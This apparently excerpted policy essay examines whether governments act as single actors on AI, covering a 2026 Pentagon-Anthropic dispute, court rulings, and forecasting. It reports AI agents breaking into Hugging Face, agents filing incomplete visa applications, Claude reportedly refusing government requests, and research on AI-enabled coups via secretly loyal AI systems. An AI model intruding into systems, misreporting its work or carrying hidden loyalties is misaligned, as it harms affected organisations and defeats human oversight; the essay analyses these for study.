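Civilian agencies continued to show interest in Claude. The Energy Department's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it, and the Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had temporarily blocked the president's order to the agencies on 26 March, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. The commission was therefore free to choose Claude without defying the president.

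On 2 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and that he trusted it. The next day Michael, a top Pentagon official, posted that the company was still a supply chain risk. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) concluded that the administration was "not entirely aligned".

The two men's jobs may explain some of this disagreement. Earlier in the year the government had issued an export control directive to suspend access to two of Anthropic's newer models, according to a notice on the company's website. The Commerce Department handles most export controls. When Lutnick said that Anthropic had "done what we asked", he may have been thinking of that dispute, and Michael of the one about weapons and surveillance. If so, each statement could be true of the speaker's own department, but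 a company deciding whether to buy Claude could hardly have known that.

Trump's tone also changed. In February he had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". He later met Amodei twice and praised him warmly, but the Pentagon still announced within a week that it had stopped using Claude.

### Two courts

Judge Lin's order of 26 March restored the situation that existed before the dispute. She wrote that it did not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers (Lin (2026)). The order also did not cover the designation under the purchasing law, which was before the federal appeals court in Washington, so Michael was not necessarily defying Lin when he reportedly said that the ban stood regardless. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply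 chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed one company's possible financial losses against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war, and favoured the government.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, exactly six months after Trump's order. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements and denied it a fair process, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. She called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim" and treated the reported use of Mythos as evidence that the government's security concerns were not sincere (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

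The Washington court decided the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivering it, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused the government's requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

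The judges were independent of the administration and applied different laws, so their two rulings do not show that it was divided. The rulings also do not settle why officials acted. Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The majority in Washington gave more weight to whether Hegseth's stated reasons were adequate, which they could be even if officials had acted out of anger.

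On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

### No policy, a late one or a bargaining position

The government may never have had a single policy towards Anthropic. The best evidence is the NSA's reported use of Mythos and the terms the Pentagon gave OpenAI. OpenAI, which announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the time of the February ultimatum, says its contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI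 that look much like the ones it punished Anthropic for demanding. But OpenAI's public description may leave out wording that mattered to the negotiators. Or officials may have cared less about the limits than about Anthropic's refusal to give way.

The government may instead have had one policy, which the Pentagon carried out about five weeks late. The Pentagon's conduct fits this reading well. Hegseth made his determination, the department told contractors to report how far they relied on Claude and start replacing it, and government lawyers were still defending the ban in November. Michael said much the same thing about Anthropic in September and November. But Trump's order covered every agency, and Lin suspended it after a month, so nobody can say whether the civilian agencies would eventually have obeyed.

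The mixed signals may also have been bargaining. In February the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a security risk. It also threatened to force the company to remove its limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. They make more sense as ways to pressure Anthropic into agreeing. On 5 March Amodei wrote that the two sides had held productive talks over the previous several days.

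Bargaining is a weaker explanation of what happened later. The Pentagon carried out its threat, paid the cost of replacing Claude and kept the label on Anthropic. If officials offered after the spring to lift it in exchange for a concession, they did not publicise the offer. Lutnick's praise and Michael's hostility might have been parts of one plan, but there is no good evidence that anyone coordinated them. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about the administration's lack of coordination.

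The Pentagon might instead have been bargaining with the whole industry. A department that wants other suppliers to take its threats seriously has a reason to carry one out, even if doing so does it some harm. Lin's finding about making a public example fits this explanation, but OpenAI's contracts suggest that the example did not make every supplier give up its limits.

Bargaining therefore best explains the events of February and early March, and a single policy explains most of what the Pentagon did afterwards. Neither explains well what the rest of the government did.

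### What a forecaster could have known in March

Suppose that in mid-March a forecaster had treated the US government as one actor and assumed that its public orders expressed what it wanted.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops using Claude by the end of August | It said on 5 October that it had stopped |
| Every other agency stops too | Lin blocked the order, and at least one agency bought Claude afterwards |
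| No part of the Defense Department uses a new Anthropic model | The NSA reportedly used Mythos |
| The Pentagon refuses similar limits from other suppliers | OpenAI says its contracts include some |
| Senior officials agree about the company in public | Lutnick and Michael contradicted each other within a day |

The forecaster would have been nearly right about the Pentagon, which matters most for predicting military use, and mostly wrong about everyone else. The score for the Pentagon forecast depends on the deadline in the question. A forecast of a 90% chance that the Pentagon would stop by 31 August would get a Brier score of 0.81, which is very bad, while the same forecast for 31 December would get 0.01, provided the Pentagon's statement is true.

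Knowing about the quarrels inside the Pentagon might have made the forecast worse. In March, during a war, reporters heard that staff preferred Claude, that replacing it could take over a year and that some offices were stalling. An analyst who relied heavily on these reports could easily have predicted that Hegseth would back down. The official who bet on a settlement knew the government from the inside, and he was wrong about the outcome. If he worked for a civilian agency, though, Lin's injunction let him keep using Claude.

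Even treating the government as a single actor did not lead to one forecast. Someone who considered the government's interests, and knew how useful Claude was in the war, might have expected a settlement, while someone who considered its orders would have expected a ban. Neither could have predicted Judge Lin's decision of 26 March from the government's goals, and that decision determined whether the civilian agencies had to obey the orders.

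## What this means for predicting governments' use of advanced AI

Many forecasts about advanced AI assume that somebody in the government can turn a national interest into action. They predict that because AI will matter enormously to national power and states want power, the state will seize the AI companies, or race or sabotage its rivals. The first premise may well be true, but the conclusion follows only if the assumption holds, and Replicator showed how hard it can be to get drones delivered even when there is a national interest in having them.

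### A government project by 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2024. In "The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He thought it insane to expect the government to let a start-up develop machines much cleverer than people. He expected a few frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, to convince officials to act. The companies would then "voluntarily" merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

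Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, and recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for atomic research funding and at first got only $6,000. His forecast still depends on a unitary actor at the next step. He expects scientists, executives and officials to agree that superintelligence is near, and assumes the project will follow. But people can agree that something is vital and still disagree about what to do and who should do it.

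The events of late 2026 look more like that. In July many AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, an event close to the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner meant. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises. The companies would monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board members review the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

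(The same day Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The government's own broadcaster went along, as the headline of VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* shows. An order is easy to carry out when it only changes a word.)

Other offices used their existing powers to address AI, without taking over any company. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate policy that Trump announced on 4 October (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). A month later, the Justice Department set up its own task force to counter foreign governments and criminals who might misuse American AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched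 something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and that the energy secretary spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Yet in October 2026, Ackerman (2026) was still urging the government to undertake such a project in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

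Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it may yet come true. He says the project might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, which is vague enough that, on a generous reading, a large defence contract would count. Anyone who wants to score the forecast should decide now what would fulfil it, for example a government veto over the training of a company's largest model.

One reply to Aschenbrenner is that his premises also fit electricity, steel and computing. Every army needs them, but governments mostly remained customers. They kept the last steps secret, such as the design of a bomber, and left the rest of the industry alone. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of the process. If this reply is right, even a united government would have little reason to seize the AI companies. The reply gets weaker as models need less further work by their users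 to become dangerous.

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) gives another reason for a united government to hesitate. Private experts innovate best when the state leaves them alone, but then it cannot control what they make or who gets it. Every arrangement sacrifices some innovation or some control, so the government keeps changing its approach. Johansen and Kruck find that the United States has moved from collaborating with companies on autonomous weapons to soft regulation, then to trying to build its own capacity, and then to strict rules. A single actor with two conflicting goals could produce these reversals, so they are not necessarily the work of rival departments.

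Johansen and Kruck's theory predicts strict rules with penalties when technology is changing fast and rivalry between states is intense. Both conditions seemed to hold in 2026, but the accord was neither strict nor enforceable. However, their theory is about military innovation, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits their prediction better.

A narrower version of Aschenbrenner's forecast could still be right even if governments don't act as single actors. A few officials with money and the president's backing could start a project, as they did in 1942. Those officials were able to hide the Manhattan Project from Congress partly because it took only about 0.4% of national income in its most expensive year. A trillion dollars would be roughly 3% today, so Congress would have to agree. Democrats won majorities there in November 2026, and at least one Democratic representative wants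 to pause advanced AI development altogether.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang began from similar premises in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) but reached a different conclusion. They argued that a country close to dominating the world through AI would frighten its rivals into sabotaging its project. The rivals might start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Since each country would expect this, none would try to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

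The argument holds only if both countries are unitary actors. The threatening country must act only once it judges that a project has crossed a threshold, and the threatened country must be able to stop its own project.

The threat of sabotage remains credible even when a government is divided, because sabotage takes few people and a single intelligence agency might carry it out. But deterrence also needs a promise that a country will be safe if it holds back. If three agencies each independently had a 20% chance of sabotaging a rival's project in a given year, regardless of what their leaders wanted or what the rival did, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The rival would have good reason to be afraid but much less reason to hold back, since restraint would not protect it from those attacks.

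Restraint is also harder for the threatened country. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a powerful model, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A threat that frightens the president will work only if he can make the companies stop in time.

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had announced an attack on the other's AI projects. This hardly tests the theory, because there would also be no attacks if deterrence were working, and a competent saboteur would make the damage look like an accident.

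### Racing, and believing in a race

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, objects to the label "arms race". In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he noted that AI accounted for only about 1% of the American defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which the military that works out how best to use the technology gains the advantage.

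The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had earlier written down what an arms race requires. If *x* is one country's stock of arms and *y* is its rival's, then *x* grows at the rate

*ky* − *ax* + *g*,

where *k* is how strongly the country reacts to its rival, *a* is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* is everything else that pushes it to arm. The rival follows the same equation with *x* and *y* swapped. If *k* = 0.25, *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 10, both countries end up with 40 units of arms. If *k* = 0, they end up with 20. In both cases, two countries that start with 10 units will arm at the same time, and an outsider could easily call it a race. But in the second case neither is reacting to the other. Each may be arming because its own officers and manufacturers want more.

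The race argument assumes a unitary actor to explain *k*, the strength of a country's reaction to its rival, because somebody has to see what the rival is doing and adjust the whole national effort. Richardson did not assume a rational actor, since he said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. American policy on computer chips suggests a weaker or more selective reaction. According to VOA, the United States restricts China's access to high-end chips but has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 under licence. A government that cared only about winning would be unlikely to allow those sales, but one that also wanted export income, or whose departments disagreed, might.

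Scharre's main worry is that belief in a race could lead militaries to cut corners on testing. This could happen even if a military does not act as a single actor. It is enough for many offices to believe in the race, or to find the idea useful when they ask for money.

The "missile gap" shows how such a belief can grow. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November the Gaither committee, a panel of American advisers, warned of a coming Soviet lead. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* that by the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. He recalls that the 1961 estimate was four, when the United States had about forty.

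The analysts had combined what the Soviet Union could build with what they assumed it wanted. They reasoned that if Moscow wanted to dominate the world, and a lead in missiles would help, it would surely build them. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The analysts got the number badly wrong mainly because they assumed the Soviet Union wanted a first strike, not because they treated it as a single actor. Khrushchev had great power over the decision, and he seems to have preferred a cheap bluff to a large force of clumsy early missiles.

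Whether the government was unified mattered more on the American side, where the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile build-up, estimated a larger Soviet force than the Army and Navy did. Correcting the overestimate also did harm. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and by Ellsberg's account the speech looked like a deliberately humiliating answer.

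Forecasters who infer from China's talent and factories that it is racing to build superintelligence could repeat the analysts' mistake. They need separate evidence of what Chinese leaders want and whether anyone has committed the money and computers to building it.

### Whether autocracies are more unitary

The best-known research on how China makes decisions suggests that even a ruler who can dismiss or imprison anyone cannot give a government one purpose. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied large energy projects such as the Three Gorges dam. A ministry and a province had the same rank, so neither could give the other orders. Supporters of a project had to bargain for enough agreement, or persuade a top leader to step in. Scholars call this "fragmented authoritarianism".

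Lieberthal and Oksenberg's findings may be a poor guide to military AI, because they studied mostly economic decisions, long before Xi Jinping took power. Xi has since taken charge of many of the committees that settle disputes between departments, and an army has a clearer chain of command than an energy project. It is unclear from recent events how firmly Xi controls the military. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. The purge shows that Xi can remove almost anyone, but also that he could not rely on men who had risen under him.

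An autocrat may also decide alone based on bad information. Scharre told Rodriguez about VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s that was supposed to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. KGB officers filed bogus reports because their superiors judged them by how much information they sent in, a problem that a better computer would not have fixed.

China's armed forces also seem to have trouble adopting AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick read dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether officers could trust the systems. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies.

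This makes it hard to know what to expect from Xi's recent promises. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aims included sharing ways to test models and setting up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

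The dialogue is only slight evidence against the idea that two great powers must race, because talks require little of either side and even bitter rivals want to avoid accidents. The agreement on human control depends more on organisations. Liao warned that unless leaders specify which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders in a war may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An analyst who wants to predict what a Chinese or American unit will do should therefore ask whether anybody has turned the presidents' understanding into an order.

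### When a threat brings a government together

Divisions within a government may matter less in an emergency, when predictions matter most. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Covid, which few American politicians took seriously in February 2020. By the end of March, most of the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend more than 10% of national income. The Senate passed the main relief bill 96 to 0.

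This is good evidence that a clear threat can unite a government behind a large decision. But in the same weeks, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty tests, and state governors imposed different rules. Congress agreed on spending much faster than officials could agree on how to trace the virus.

Officials also have to see the threat the same way. Those who heard about the break-in at Hugging Face could conclude that companies need auditors, that prosecutors should be tougher, or that the government should build the technology itself. An enemy attack with AI would probably unite them more than an accident at an American company. Even then, they might agree to pause AI development rather than start a government project to build it.

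### Subordinates who cannot refuse

Leaders depend on routines and bargaining partly because they need other people to do the work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end that need. Anyone who wanted to seize power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A leader might replace them with AI systems loyal only to him, and a developer might secretly build in such loyalties. A few people might also keep the most capable models for themselves. The paper is mainly about coups, but the same changes would make a government much more like a single actor.

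Scharre describes a military version of this. Armies have squads, companies and battalions because no commander can give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. Drones that coordinate with one another might need far fewer people between them and their commander.

People in the chain of command have sometimes prevented disasters. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to report an attack, but he reasoned that the Americans would have launched far more than five and decided it was a false alarm. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would be safer with the government than with a company, partly because generals who refuse illegal orders act as a check. If Davidson and his co-authors are right, the project Aschenbrenner predicts could remove that check.

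Current AI systems, however, do not always follow instructions. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests that summer. A leader who replaced officials with such systems still could not rely on orders being carried out as intended. Companies that train the models may also keep some power to refuse, as Anthropic tried to do. And if each department buys its own AI and gives it the department's own goals, the old disputes between departments may continue, but faster.

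The speed of military AI might itself take control away from leaders. Two leaders could end up in a war that neither chose, even if their weapons worked exactly as ordered. Scharre compares the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another faster than anyone can intervene. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, but he sees no equivalent in war.

Obedience would also make leaders' mistakes take effect faster. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) describes how the Army reorganised itself in the 1950s into "atomic-ready" battle groups, which were too small for long battles. The change took nearly a decade and left the Army less prepared for real missions. Plummer thinks bureaucratic inertia may now be protecting the Pentagon from its own enthusiasm for AI.

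A forecaster can address the objection by asking, for each task, whether orders still have to pass through people before they are carried out. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, where its adoption does not depend on factories or trucks, so forecasts that assume slow or reluctant subordinates will probably fail there first.

### One forecast, step by step

Suppose someone asks in early December 2026 whether any federal law, regulation or presidential order in force on 31 March 2027 will require the makers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents. Voluntary promises and terms in government contracts do not count.

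Public statements give conflicting signs of whether the administration will regulate AI. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, said on 17 October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reported that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, two days before Clayton spoke. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, while VOA quotes Trump opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology. An analyst who treated the administration as one speaker could defend almost any forecast by choosing which of these accounts to believe.

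**Who must agree?** This depends on the legal route.

| Route | Who must agree | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| New law | Both houses of Congress and Trump, or two-thirds of each house without him | Usually many months |
| Ordinary regulation | An agency with the legal power and, in practice, the White House | A draft, a period for public comment, then normally 30 days before it takes effect |
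| Presidential order under an existing law | Trump | Possibly weeks |

The last route has a precedent in President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their most powerful models. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the requirement. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

If nobody decides, the voluntary accord continues. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to meet by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would break no law by missing these dates. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, asks who will audit the auditors. The default therefore strongly favours "no".

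**What has the president delegated?** The Pentagon's Emil Michael is to build a system through which companies report incidents. He can probably do much of this without another decision by Trump, but he alone cannot require companies to use it. A working voluntary system by March is therefore much more likely than a mandatory one, and it might make a mandatory one seem less urgent.

Trump can stop a regulation or an order before it takes effect. After that, a company could ask a court to suspend it, as Anthropic did with the ban on its products.

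**How long would it take to carry out?** The task force's 120 days run from 15 October to 12 February, which leaves 47 days before the deadline. An agency that waited for the recommendations could hardly write a rule, take comments and let 30 days pass in that time, so almost all the probability of a "yes" comes from a possible presidential order.

A forecaster might estimate a 15% chance that Trump signs such an order by mid-March, a 50% chance that its requirement is then in force by the end of the month, and a 90% chance that no court has suspended it. Multiplying these gives about 7%. Adding one percentage point for a law and another for an ordinary regulation brings the forecast to about 9%. These are rough judgments, but each concerns a particular person or step, so the forecaster can correct one without starting again.

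The chance should be considerably higher with a deadline of 31 December 2027, because the new Congress would have had almost a year and an agency could have finished an ordinary regulation. The forecast for the March question should change very little after another speech by Clayton, but a lot after a leaked draft of an order or an incident serious enough for Trump to take up the issue himself.
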